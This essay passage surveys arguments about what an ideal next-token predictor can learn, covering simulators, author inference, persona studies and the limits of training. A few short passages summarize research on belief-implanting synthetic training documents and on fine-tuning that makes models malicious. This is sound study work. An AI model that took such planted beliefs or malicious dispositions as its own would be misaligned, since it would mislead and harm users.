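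Sutton had made a broader case with David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). They accept that imitating humans can reproduce many human abilities competently, but think that imitation alone probably can't reach superhuman intelligence on many important topics. They argue that new theorems and scientific breakthroughs lie outside existing human data, and that an imitator may also inherit mistaken ways of thinking. An imitator trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits in objects, and one trained on thought from 1,000 years ago might have explained it by God. People moved beyond these explanations by testing their ideas against the world, and Silver and Sutton argue that a system that can't do this becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

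Their remedy is learning from experience. They cite AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof-checking program. Both men have since founded companies to pursue this approach. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton wants to build an AI that learns in real time. Huang and Lin, who invested in Silver's company, write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that it will use no pretraining.

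Sutton exempts some systems that contain a language model from this ceiling. In a speech covered in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he said that discovery requires producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the ones that work, and that models that only generate lack the evaluation step. He counted AlphaProof and the programming assistant Claude Code among the systems capable of true discovery, because they can use a proof checker or a test run to identify which attempts succeeded.

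This fits the averaging argument, which assumes that nobody selects among the answers. But if 5% of a model's samples solve a problem, a hundred independent samples will include at least one solution 99.4% of the time, and a checker can pick it out.

### Replies to Sutton

Patel returned to the interview a few days later in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025). He agreed that pretraining teaches a model what a human was likely to say, but argued that it matters more whether this helps the model learn from ground truth afterwards. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he pointed to AlphaGo, which became superhuman even though it started with human games. Base models further trained with reinforcement learning have performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, and nobody knew how to reach that level from scratch. Patel therefore thought the question of whether to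 call the starting point a model of the world or a model of humans was largely semantic.

That is a good reply to Sutton's forecast that language models are a dead end, but it doesn't challenge the limit on what prediction alone will produce, because every success it cites came after training on something other than prediction. The distinction also matters for a loss-optimal predictor. In the 70/30 example, a model of the writers puts a probability of 0.7 on the false answer, while a model of the facts should put almost none there.

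In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accused Sutton of a kind of essentialism, in which people declare that language models can never do one thing because they lack another, and don't change their minds when shown a model doing it. One commenter on the post argued that reward is unnecessary, because a system that only minimizes its prediction errors still has to compress its data, and so learns abstractions and a model of the world. Another defended the view that a model is limited by its training data, arguing that if everything in the data about the origin of life were replaced with plausible but subtly wrong theories, the model would repeat them.

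A loss-optimal predictor would certainly repeat these theories about the origin of life. It might also learn from correct chemistry elsewhere in the corpus that they couldn't work, but its loss would still be higher if it left them out when predicting texts on the subject. So the two commenters may both be right, one about what the system represents and the other about what it writes.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, accepts part of Sutton's premise. In a passage that Willison quotes, he describes training as "imitation of humans and the data that they've put on the Internet", and calls the results ghosts or spirits rather than animals. But he disagrees with Sutton about the alternative. Mowshowitz summarizes his answer in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, writing that animals don't learn everything from their own experience either, because evolution has already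 shaped their brains.

### What a perfect copy may need inside

The faithful-imitator view is mistaken if it implies that a system is only as capable as its samples suggest. Cao and Vempala point out that predicting a document token by token is statistically equivalent to generating it whole, but can require a very different amount of computation. One of their examples is factoring, as in Yudkowsky's essay. Another is a kind of logic puzzle in which the solver must make a long formula true by setting each variable to true or false. Nobody knows a fast method for solving all such puzzles, but checking a proposed solution is easy, so even a very simple test could detect a copy that was bad at solving them. A copy that no test can tell from the original must therefore have more ability than the people who wrote the text needed. This is compatible with the theorem about recurrent networks because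 the theorem's limit on the network is a modest size, while its running time may grow at least exponentially with the length of the passage.

The claim about samples at temperature 1 still holds, but we can't infer the system's abilities from those samples. A predictor able to answer every question in the first quiz correctly could assign the same probabilities as one that had only learned how often each answer appears.

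A thought experiment from Patel's restatement of Sutton's position helps separate writing from ability. A model trained on everything up to 1900, he suggests, probably couldn't come up with relativity. The loss-optimal predictor of that corpus would explain the planets by Newton's laws, because its writers did. But the corpus would also contain tables of Mercury's observed positions, and astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's laws predict. To predict the tables well, the system would have to account for the discrepancy, either with an equivalent of Einstein's theory or with a small unexplained correction. It would still write Newtonian essays in both cases, so a reader couldn't tell from them which it had used.

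The Olympiad results don't settle this for real models either. They show that a system that was first trained to predict human text can end up solving problems that most people can't. But the medals came after reinforcement learning, which may have brought out an ability the base model already had or created a new one.

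## The view that the optimum infers who is writing and continues as them

The 57% quiz score in the three-author example applies when the text contains no clues about who is answering, but real pages nearly always contain some. On the third view, a loss-optimal predictor works mainly by inferring from the text so far what kind of process is producing it, then continuing as that process would. janus gave the view its usual name in *Simulators*, published in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out.

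### The rule and the characters

Early writers on AI safety expected advanced AI to be an agent pursuing a goal, a genie carrying out commands or an oracle answering questions, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten's summary of the essay. janus argued that GPT-3 was none of these. It could write a character who pursued a goal, but a different prompt (the text a model is given to continue) would produce a character with the opposite goal. Given a question, it might answer or add more questions, since in documents a question can be followed by either. janus relays a story about a user who got a poor answer, then got a good one by asking how a super-smart AI would reply.

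janus writes that pretraining rewards "Bayes-optimal conditional inference over the prior of the training distribution". The prior is how common each kind of document is in the corpus, and conditional inference means revising those proportions based on the text so far. Repeated sampling extends the text step by step, much as a physics program computes a planet's orbit. janus therefore calls the model a simulator and the people and things in its text simulacra.

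When a student fails an exam, the laws of physics governed every movement of the pen, but nobody concludes that the laws of physics should have studied harder. janus thinks people make this mistake about GPT when they treat one wrong answer as a measure of the whole model. The answer is evidence about the character that the prompt set up, and another prompt might set up a character who gets it right. (The analogy is inexact, as janus warns. A trained network stores facts about chemistry, for example, and the laws of physics don't.)

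The same distinction led janus to reject the idea that GPT is an agent that wants to predict text well. Such an agent would try to make future text more predictable. But a model doesn't generate any text during pretraining, so training never rewards it for influencing what it will have to predict.

### Inferring the writer from a mistake

Suppose half the writers in a corpus are informed and answer factual questions correctly 95% of the time. The other half are misinformed and answer correctly 10% of the time. Each document contains several answers by one unnamed writer. Before the first answer, the loss-optimal predictor's probability that it will be right is

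$$0.5\times 0.95 + 0.5\times 0.10 = 0.525$$

If the first answer is wrong, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the writer is informed:

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.05}{0.5\times 0.05 + 0.5\times 0.90} \approx 0.053$$

The next answer is then right with probability 0.053 × 0.95 + 0.947 × 0.10, or about 0.145. The same calculation covers other openings.

| Answers so far | Probability that the writer is informed | Probability that the next answer is right |
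|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.525 |
| One wrong | 0.053 | 0.145 |
| One right | 0.905 | 0.87 |
| One right, one wrong | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Two wrong | 0.003 | 0.10 |

The middle column is a belief state, which is the set of probabilities an observer assigns to a source's hidden states given the source's output so far. Researchers have looked for belief states inside neural networks.

A single mistake cuts the chance of a correct answer from about a half to about a seventh, even if the predictor represents every right answer. A user who makes an error in a prompt can therefore expect more errors in the continuation. When whole documents are sampled at temperature 1, roughly half are mostly right and the other half mostly wrong, as in the corpus, rather than each getting about half the answers right.

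### The price of not knowing the author

A predictor that has to infer the author will do worse than one that knows the author from the start, but not by much. Let $\pi_a$ be author $a$'s share of the documents and $f_a(x)$ the probability that this author writes document $x$. The optimal predictor's probability for the document is a sum over all authors, so it is at least as large as author $a$'s own term:

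$$q(x)=\sum_i \pi_i f_i(x)\;\ge\;\pi_a f_a(x)$$

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

$$\log\frac{1}{q(x)}\;\le\;\log\frac{1}{f_a(x)}+\log\frac{1}{\pi_a}$$

The left side is the predictor's total loss on the document. The first term on the right is the total loss of a predictor that knew the author from the start. Not knowing the author therefore adds at most $\log(1/\pi_a)$ to the total loss, however long the document is.

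In the example, the extra loss is at most 1 bit. Over ten answers, a predictor that knew the type of writer would lose 3.8 bits on average, and one that ignored the earlier answers would lose 10. The optimal predictor would lose at most 4.8. For an author who wrote one in every million documents, the extra loss is at most 20 bits, or 0.02 bits per token over a thousand tokens.

This bound concerns information and doesn't limit the work involved. The predictor still needs an accurate $f_a$ for every author, and a million of those could be very hard to learn.

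The bound also clarifies Yudkowsky's example of the invented word "mongo". If all 8 billion people are equally likely to be speaking, not knowing who is speaking adds at most 33 bits to the total loss. A mind that has read the speaker's whole social media history may already have all of that information before the speaker says anything. Its remaining uncertainty is then about what the speaker is thinking at that moment. We could count every possible state of mind as a separate author, but each would have a tiny share of the text, and the bound would be too loose to be useful.

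### A network that learned to do this

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) built a corpus that a network could predict well only by inferring the author. The corpus is an imaginary encyclopedia with three kinds of contributor. The first believes the statements in set A, the second believes those in a different set B, and the third believes all the statements in both, even where they contradict each other. Each article consists of ten statements by one unnamed contributor.

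Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles and sampled from it. Of the sampled articles, 31% fitted the first kind of contributor, 33% fitted the second, and the remaining 36% could only have come from the third. A simple classifier given only the network's internal activity at the fifth token identified the kind of contributor 98% of the time. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first kind, the network produced statements from set A 89% of the time.

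Andreas concludes that a model trained on authors who disagree has no beliefs as a whole, and that beliefs exist only for the particular authors it is modelling. That is true of the encyclopedia, where knowing which statements are true doesn't help the model predict the text. It is less clear for a real corpus, where representing the facts themselves helps the model predict measurements and program outputs.

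Larger models make similar inferences, though unreliably. Andreas gave a version of GPT-3 a story in which Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When Pat was a physicist in the story, the model wrote that Pat expected them to fall at the same rate. When Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expected the ball to land first, and added that this was wrong. But in another sample, the narrator says both that they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died and that she always made it for them as a child, which no author with coherent beliefs would write.

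### Inferring more than the author

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) doubt that a capable model could represent only the author, because what people write depends on their surroundings. They expect it to represent the writer's immediate environment in the most detail and distant events more roughly, since distant events help less in predicting the next token.

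They compare the corpus to the output of a camera. People write about some of what happens in the world, and a program collects, filters and tokenizes some of what they write. A good predictor has to model this process as well as the world itself. Given a prompt, it infers which states of the world would most likely have produced that text.

A predictor with more knowledge may therefore infer something different from the same words. Their example is a text in which Evan Hubinger moves away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wants to be near his family. A model with the information that he grew up there would have to infer another reason, perhaps an earthquake.

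Prompts can supply only observations, not facts. If a user wants to know what would follow if a diamond were in a vault, they can only provide text that describes it there, and the model will infer whatever usually causes such text. If a prompt contains the title and methods of an experiment that nobody could afford to run, the most likely author is someone who made it up, so the best prediction is a set of invented results.

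### What it shares with the first two views

Supporters of the faithful-imitator view can accept all of this. Across all documents sampled from the two-type predictor, 52.5% of answers are right, as in the corpus, and inferring the writer's type only determines which documents the mistakes appear in.

Yudkowsky's claim about ability also holds. To tell an expert from a crank and continue either one's writing, a predictor needs to represent what the expert knows and how the crank goes wrong. janus's "prediction orthogonality thesis" is the general claim that a predictor can simulate agents with any goals and any level of competence up to the limit of its own power.

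janus does object to calling this imitation. Almost every useful prompt is new, and a model that has learned how words combine can continue descriptions of situations that no document contains. The loss constrains the continuation only for prompts that could occur in the corpus distribution, though, and janus acknowledges that many different rules could fit the training text equally well and diverge outside it.

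### Whether "simulator" adds anything to "predictor"

The reviewer who accused Yudkowsky of a motte-and-bailey also complained that he didn't cite janus or argue for his closing claim that GPTs are "not Imitators, nor Simulators, but Predictors". In his handaxe comparison, the nearest thing he gives to an argument, he rejects the idea that a GPT has one part that can be anybody and another that picks whom to be. The Bayesian account doesn't need such parts, since a network could arrive at the same probabilities another way.

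One commenter replied to Yudkowsky that people use "GPT" for two things, and that "simulator" is the right word for one of them. In janus's usage, a predictor outputs probabilities and repeated sampling turns it into a simulator, so the two terms are compatible.

Ryan Greenblatt, in *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame*, would still drop the word "simulator", because he thinks it makes people imagine the model running one particular scene, whereas a prediction covers every process that could have produced the text. He gave a model the opening of a news story in which John McCain is seen bartending at a seedy nightclub. Greenblatt estimates that the model assigned about 90% probability to the text coming from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, but it presumably couldn't identify which of the paper's writers wrote it, or when. Defenders of the word answered that they had always understood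 a simulation as a spread of possibilities that narrows as the text goes on. One of them added that "prediction" can mislead too, because it suggests an agent that wants a low loss.

His second problem is that a good predictor can be a bad simulator. A model could assign a 1% probability at every step to a token that never occurs in the corpus, and 100% once that token has appeared. This would add only about 0.015 bits per token to the loss, yet 99.996% of samples a thousand tokens long would contain the token and then repeat it to the end.

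In another of Greenblatt's examples, the first 30 tokens of every document are a hash of the next 30. A model that can't reverse the hash will almost never generate a matching pair, but it can easily check whether a pair matches. It could therefore recognize its own output and do anything from then on without affecting its training loss. He notes that neither example applies to the exact optimum.

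*You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* describes a model writing reviews of nonexistent films in the voices of famously truthful characters. It argues that a simulation of such a character should admit to not having heard of the film. This behavior is a problem for the view that the model simulates the character alone, but it is consistent with inference over whole documents. People who write reviews have nearly always seen the film, so a text that opens as a review is evidence that the film exists.

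### Whether a model keeps a role's beliefs apart from its own

This mathematics does not require a network to contain separate characters, or to keep a character's beliefs separate from the facts. Researchers have looked for both, but mostly in assistants, so the results are indirect evidence about a pure predictor.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends janus's view to assistants, proposing that pretraining teaches a model many characters and that later training mainly selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) compared patterns of internal activity for many kinds of character and found that the main axis along which they differ is how close the model is to its usual Assistant. According to Marks and colleagues, the same axis exists in base models, where it appears to represent people who resemble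 an assistant.

They also report a result that doesn't fit a neutral simulator. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless task (heads) and a request for help poisoning a city's water (tails). The model gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across many versions, its base model typically gave each side about 50%, so the Assistant's preferences had affected the prediction of a coin flip in the user's message.

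Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had the model Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past, including Darwin, and wrote false statements that each character would have believed, such as that an aether transmits light. To test whether the model believed these statements, they applied a truth probe, a simple classifier that separates true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. A score of 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones.

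After training on 300 answers in a character's voice, the model identified itself as that character 98% of the time, but the character's false beliefs moved only 0.05 toward "true". When challenged, the model defended them 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements the character would also accept. It often backed down while staying in character.

Other kinds of training had larger effects. A longer procedure, which also trained the model on the character's descriptions of itself, changed the probe's score for the false beliefs by 0.12, and the model defended them 62% of the time. Training on bad medical advice, which can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations, changed the score for falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. The probe may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds, since the characters' false beliefs scored 0.43 after the first kind of training,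 which had hardly changed their score.

In *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* (2026), researchers tried to give an assistant a false belief by describing it as having one. They trained Qwen3-32B on about 20,000 synthetic documents stating, for instance, that Qwen3 is wrong about a detail of biochemistry. If the network merely predicts what Qwen3 would do, it should make that mistake when a prompt calls it Qwen3 but not when it is called Claude.

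It did so to a moderate extent for most of the harmless errors, and much less for dangerous ones, such as a mistake about when a toxic gas can form. When the researchers put documents in the prompt instead of training on them, the model attributed the false belief to Qwen3 but didn't act on it. They had expected a stronger effect, and concluded that the model is mostly well described as simply being Qwen3. Even the moderate effect may not come from prediction. Explicitly asking the model to role-play Qwen3 produced the biochemistry error most often, so a prompt that only named Qwen3 may have worked as a weaker request to role-play.

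## The view that the optimum says little about trained networks

The exact optimum doesn't determine how a network such as Qwen3 will act when a prompt calls it Claude, and on a fourth view it determines very little else about the networks people train. Kulveit and Christiano, both replying to Yudkowsky, accepted that the task of predicting internet text doesn't limit a system to human ability, but they doubted that we can learn much from this about systems that will never get near the minimum loss.

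### What a limited predictor can afford to learn

Kulveit builds on his comparison with the brain, which also learns by predicting what the senses will report. Alexander gives the example of a child who learns addition partly because only addition predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". Predicting the senses perfectly would require understanding everything in the observable universe that can be understood. For example, a friend of Kulveit's helped analyze the data behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, which meant modelling vast numbers of particle collisions and the detectors that recorded them. Yet nobody concludes from the difficulty of predicting the senses that human intelligence has no limits.

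In *Predictive Minds* (2023), Kulveit treats language models as unusual members of the same family as brains. The main difference he finds is that current models lack a tight feedback loop between acting in the world and perceiving the effects.

A commenter defending this position against Yudkowsky offered readers a million dollars to prove within five minutes that P ≠ NP, a conjecture in computer science, and asked whether the offer had made them smarter. One reader said it hadn't, but that they had predicted their own sensory input pretty well because they were sitting in a quiet room. Another had objected that developers modify a GPT whenever it predicts badly, while nobody performs brain surgery on people who predict wrongly. The commenter replied that brains also adjust after errors, and that the worrying difference is that brains don't multiply in size every few months.

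Kulveit thinks the important question is how a system divides limited computation among possible improvements. By the Chinchilla formula, adding a million parameters to a 70-billion-parameter model would lower its average loss by roughly 0.0000006 bits per token. Suppose a million parameters could instead store what is needed to predict one speaker's invented words, like "mongo", and saved 21 bits each time one appeared. That would lower the loss more only if those words made up more than one in every 36 million tokens, or about 39,000 appearances in Chinchilla's training text. Almost no speaker's invented words appear that often, so the network would usually do better to learn more grammar or chemistry.

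The same reasoning applies to human mistakes, which Kulveit divides into systematic and random ones. A predictor can work out a child's next wrong sum with little computation by applying the child's faulty method for adding fractions, but no such method produces typing slips. If a typist slips once in 200 words and nothing earlier in the text indicates where, the best prediction is a 0.5% chance of a slip at every word. Kulveit compares a mind that knew which random errors he would make to one that could predict lottery numbers.

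A network may well contain copies of human reasoning, including its faulty steps, because copying it takes few resources. Yudkowsky said it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do. Kulveit expects resource limits to lead to human methods in some cases and very foreign ones in others. He argues that we have to study the architectures and their limits to find out which.

### Encrypted rock-paper-scissors

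Christiano was asked why the difficulty of a task shouldn't matter when training stops well short of perfect performance. He answered with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA, a widely used cipher. (The encryption has to mix in something random. Otherwise the player could encrypt all three moves and see which one matched.)

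To win every game, a player would have to break the cipher, so perfect play is much harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a player who ignores the encrypted message and picks at random wins a third of the time. If training produces a player with that score, the difficulty of perfect play is no evidence of its ability.

The example also applies to next-token loss. If the corpus contained records of these games, with each encrypted move followed by the move itself, a predictor that ignored the encrypted moves would have a loss of 1.58 bits per move, while the loss-optimal predictor would have a loss of zero. A real network would almost certainly stay at 1.58 bits however long it trained.

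### Which way training pushes

Yudkowsky's defenders reply that his critics focus too much on the minimum. One defender conceded that the minimum doesn't show what loss a particular system will reach. But the defenders say the essay is about the gradient at the human level, which still points toward more ability.

This reply defeats the argument that imitation must stop at the human level, an argument Kulveit had already rejected, but it gives much weaker support to forecasts about trained networks. A gradient only measures the effect of small changes to the network, so it leads to an ability only if partial progress lowers the loss. In the bat farmer's case history, a slightly better understanding of the disease makes "fever" slightly easier to predict, and further understanding helps a little more. In the encrypted game, a slightly better attack on the cipher still leaves the three moves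 about equally likely, so the gradient is close to zero.

Training can also steer a network away from something it is able to do. When documents give a hash before its plaintext, the exact optimum would generate matching pairs every time. A network could also generate them, by choosing the plaintext first and then computing its hash. But in training, a network that did this would put nearly all its probability on the characters of its own hash, which would usually be wrong. If the hash uses 64 different characters, spreading the probability evenly gives a loss of only 6 bits per character. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay concluded that training would therefore favor a meaningless hash followed by unrelated text.

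Another commenter told Yudkowsky's defenders that there was no reason to think existing architectures could become such good predictors at any realistic size and with any realistic amount of text. The commenter argued that people who propose very hard prediction tasks are assuming that networks might get good at them. A defender replied that a system doesn't need to reverse hashes to be dangerous, and that nobody knows whether current methods can reach the relevant level. That is a fair reply about danger, but forecasting how well real networks will predict still requires evidence about those networks.

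### A simple task that training misses

Cryptographers design ciphers to be hard to break, so training's failure to break them is unsurprising. It is a more serious problem for arguments from the optimum if training also misses easy solutions. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task to show that this happens.

Several paths lead away from a central point, like the arms of a star, and never meet again. Each text lists the links in random order, then the start (the center), the goal (the end of one path) and the route between them. For example, if the links are 5→88, 7→12, 40→66, 7→31, 12→40 and 31→5, the start is 7 and the goal is 88, then the route is 7, 31, 5, 88. The only difficulty is choosing between 12 and 31 after 7. Working backward from the goal settles it, since 5 leads to 88, 31 leads to 5, and 7 leads to 31. The links, start and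 goal fully determine the route, so its entropy given them is zero and the loss-optimal predictor always gets it right.

During training, the network is given the correct route so far when it predicts each number. Once it has seen 7 and 31, it can predict 5 by finding the link that starts with 31. This shortcut requires no planning and works for every number except the first one after the start. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer.

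Once a network has learned the shortcut, predicting the later numbers no longer trains it to work backward. Only predicting the first step does, and a nearly correct method does no better than a guess at that step, because one mistake in working backward can lead to any answer. A network with ten candidate operations for each of five backward steps would have to find the one combination out of 100,000 that works. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue, without a formal proof, that under certain assumptions the time needed to learn from the first step alone grows exponentially with the length of the path.

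They trained networks on 200,000 examples and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. These are the percentages of routes that GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model pretrained on ordinary text, got entirely right. The number of points on each path includes the center.

| Graph | Choosing a path at random | Ordinary training | Training without the route so far | Training on the route written backward |
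|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 5 points | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 paths of 20 points | 50 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 paths of 5 points | 20 | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 paths of 5 points | 10 | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 paths of 5 points | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

After ordinary training, GPT-2 Large did no better than chance. A small transformer and Mamba, a network with a different architecture, did about as badly when trained from scratch. When the researchers supplied a random first step, GPT-2 Large followed that path to its end at least 99.7% of the time, whatever the goal was, on every graph except the one with 20 paths. Training it to predict only the first step didn't help. So the first step was hard to learn even without the shortcut. The network needed the other numbers to learn the backward method, but it couldn't learn the method from them once the shortcut predicted them.

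To train the network without showing it the route so far, the researchers replaced the earlier numbers with uninformative tokens, so that it had to predict the whole route from the links. GPT-2 Large then learned to get the first step right on three of the five graphs, which shows that it was capable of this even though ordinary training had failed to produce the ability. Writing the route backward worked on all five graphs, because each number then follows from a single link. As with Yudkowsky's primes, the same information was much easier to predict in a different order, though here neither order involves a hard computation.

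The failure would barely raise the average loss. With two paths of 20 points, a network that used the shortcut and gave each first step a 50% chance would lose only about 0.05 bits per number, even though it would take the wrong path half the time.

This failure differs from a better-known objection by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, that errors accumulate as a model generates text. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is 87%. That argument assumes that training has produced an accurate predictor, and Bachmann and Nagarajan note that a program that checks and revises the output might then repair the damage. They argue that no such program could recover a plan the network had never learned. (On this particular task, a program could simply try each path and keep the one that ends at the goal.)

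### Later tests of the failure

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) again found accuracy at chance on graphs of several sizes. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) notes that networks of this kind can represent a solution, but leaves open whether they can learn one by ordinary training. Training a network to predict more than one token ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) compared several training objectives on five paths of length five, and only the network that also learned to predict the order of upcoming tokens got every test route right.

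*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) tests the explanation by replacing the star with a branching tree, in which the points already revealed don't determine the next one. Without the shortcut, models trained the ordinary way do begin to learn to plan, though training on several future tokens still works better. This supports Bachmann and Nagarajan's account of the cause, but suggests that the shortcut isn't the whole problem.

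It is less clear how much of this applies to ordinary text. *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025) calls the task an extreme case and notes that other transformer architectures can solve it. Bachmann and Nagarajan didn't test very large models, and they acknowledge that a model whose pretraining included worked examples of path-finding might succeed. They conjecture that fiction has the same structure. An author may decide early on that a treacherous friend is a double agent, and write the betrayal to fit. A network given the betrayal first could learn to explain it afterward without learning to plan it.

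*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) extends the argument to a simpler case, where a network must name two siblings and then their parent. The natural method is to choose the parent first. But a network that sees the first sibling can learn to predict the second directly from it, by learning which children are siblings instead of which parent each child has. For a parent with 100 children, that means learning 4,950 pairs instead of 100 links.

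*How LLMs are and are not myopic* gives a reason to expect less trouble. In a transformer, later positions use the results of computation at earlier ones, so training also adjusts the earlier computation to help predict later tokens. This doesn't help with the star-shaped graphs, because the shortcut makes the later numbers easy to predict anyway. But in a detective novel the murderer's name stays hard to predict until near the end, so a network can predict it better by keeping track of the suspects from the first chapter.

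Better planning can also come with a higher next-token loss, at least in networks of limited size. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that three earlier methods, which also train a network to predict later tokens, made next-token prediction significantly worse. The paper's own method, which trains a network to predict its next internal state, avoided this problem.

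### Thinking in order to predict, or by predicting

Christiano asks whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what people say, or by predicting it. The path-finding results also show why the answer may depend on what the text contains. When the route is written backward, the text contains every step, and the network can learn to copy them one at a time. If the route is written forward, the network has to work out the steps internally before it gives the first number, without any text that shows how.

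Christiano expected real models both to imitate the steps people take and to use knowledge people lack. A model asked directly how a news story will end can use knowledge about news stories that people don't have and that the model doesn't state, but he thought imitating human steps would be most useful for most economically valuable tasks. In a later reply to Yudkowsky, Kulveit also guessed that GPT-4 had learned some of its methods independently, because they helped it predict text, and others because human writing already reflected them.

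Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes a clear case of the first kind. Researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude predicts where line breaks will fall in text. They found that it uses positions along helices in a six-dimensional space to represent quantities such as the number of characters so far, and compares these quantities by rotating the helices. People who write text with line breaks don't describe doing anything like this, so Claude can't have learned the method by copying their steps.

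## Whether predicting a source takes more than being that source

Yudkowsky claims informally that predicting a text can take more intelligence than producing it. Physicists had already studied a version of this question that mathematics can settle, with memory in place of intelligence. *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes* (Ruebeck, James and colleagues, 2017) introduces it with a mouse running from a fox. The mouse generates a path that the fox has to predict. If some paths take less memory to generate than to predict, the mouse might escape even though the fox has a bigger brain.

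### Hidden states and causal states

Computational mechanics describes a source as a hidden Markov model, which has a set of hidden states. At each step the source emits a token and either moves to another state or stays where it is, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees only the tokens. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) points out that this description fits any collection of token sequences if the number of states may be infinite. In principle it therefore covers human writing, although most of the worked examples have only a handful of states.

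An observer can predict a source as well as possible without remembering its whole past. If two pasts imply the same probabilities for everything that could follow, the observer can treat them as the same. Each group of such equivalent pasts is called a causal state of the source. A fair coin has one causal state, because no series of tosses changes the odds of the next. A source that always alternates between heads and tails has two, one for each possible last toss.

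Three quantities can then be compared, all in bits:

- $E$ is the information that the past and the future share, or how much the past reveals about what will follow.
- $C_g$, the generative memory, is the smallest entropy that a machine's hidden states can have if the machine produces the source's output with the right probabilities.
- $C_\mu$, the predictive memory, is the entropy of the causal states.

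Riechers and Crutchfield (2018), in *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part I*, give their order:

$$E \;\le\; C_g \;\le\; C_\mu$$

The first inequality holds because a machine can carry information from the past into the future only through its current state. The second holds because a perfect predictor can also generate the source's output by sampling from its probabilities, so the smallest generator is never larger than the smallest predictor.

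Prediction therefore takes at least as much memory as generation, and sometimes the same amount. For the alternating source, all three quantities equal 1 bit. The gap has to be worked out for each source, which is hard even for simple ones. Onggadinata, Tanggara and colleagues (2024), in *Ideal stochastic process modeling with post-quantum quasiprobabilistic theories*, note that there is no systematic way to find $C_g$, which researchers know only for selected cases.

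### A nearly fair coin

Ruebeck and colleagues work out one of these cases in full, in which a coin lands on the same side as last time with probability 0.55 and on the other side with probability 0.45. Over a long series, heads and tails come up equally often.

Suppose a coin repeats its last result 55% of the time. A perfect predictor has to give heads a probability of 0.55 after heads and 0.45 after tails, so it must remember the last toss. This takes one full bit, since the last toss is equally likely to have been heads or tails. It would still take one bit if the coin repeated its last result 50.1% of the time. The two causal states merge, and the predictive memory drops to zero, only when the coin repeats its last result exactly half the time.

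Löhr and Ay had proposed a three-state machine that generates the same tosses with less memory. After each toss, the machine makes a private random choice. With probability 0.9 it moves to a state in which the next toss is fair. Otherwise it moves to a state that repeats the last toss, and it has one such state for heads and one for tails. The chance of a repeat is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, as required. The machine spends 5% of its time in the state that repeats heads, 90% in the fair state and 5% in the state that repeats tails, so its memory is

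$$0.9\log_2\frac{1}{0.9} + 2\times 0.05\log_2\frac{1}{0.05} \approx 0.57 \text{ bits}$$

The machine saves memory because it needs to store the last toss only when it is about to repeat it. A predictor has no access to the machine's private choice, so it has to store the last toss every time in case it is repeated. If the predictor were given the machine's state, it would predict better than any observer of the tosses alone, with an average loss of 0.9 bits instead of 0.993.

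Ruebeck and colleagues found a smaller generator than this machine, with two states. The first state always gives heads, and the second gives heads 45% of the time. After tails the generator always goes to the second state, and after heads it goes there with probability 9/11. It spends 1/11 of its time in the first state, so the entropy of its state is 0.44 bits.

| | States | Bits |
|---|---|---|
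| Information shared by past and future | – | 0.007 |
| Smallest generator | 2 | 0.44 |
| Löhr and Ay's generator | 3 | 0.57 |
| Smallest predictor | 2 | 1 |

The result proves that prediction and generation are different tasks with different best solutions, but two details limit its importance. First, entropy measures the average memory per machine when the states of many copies can be compressed together. A single machine with two states needs a full bit to record its current state, so by that standard the smallest generator and the smallest predictor need the same amount of memory. Second, the predictor's extra memory barely improves its predictions. Remembering the last toss lowers its loss only from 1 bit to 0.993, so a network with limited capacity would gain little from this, just as it would gain little from learning one speaker's invented words.

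### Beliefs about a state that keeps changing

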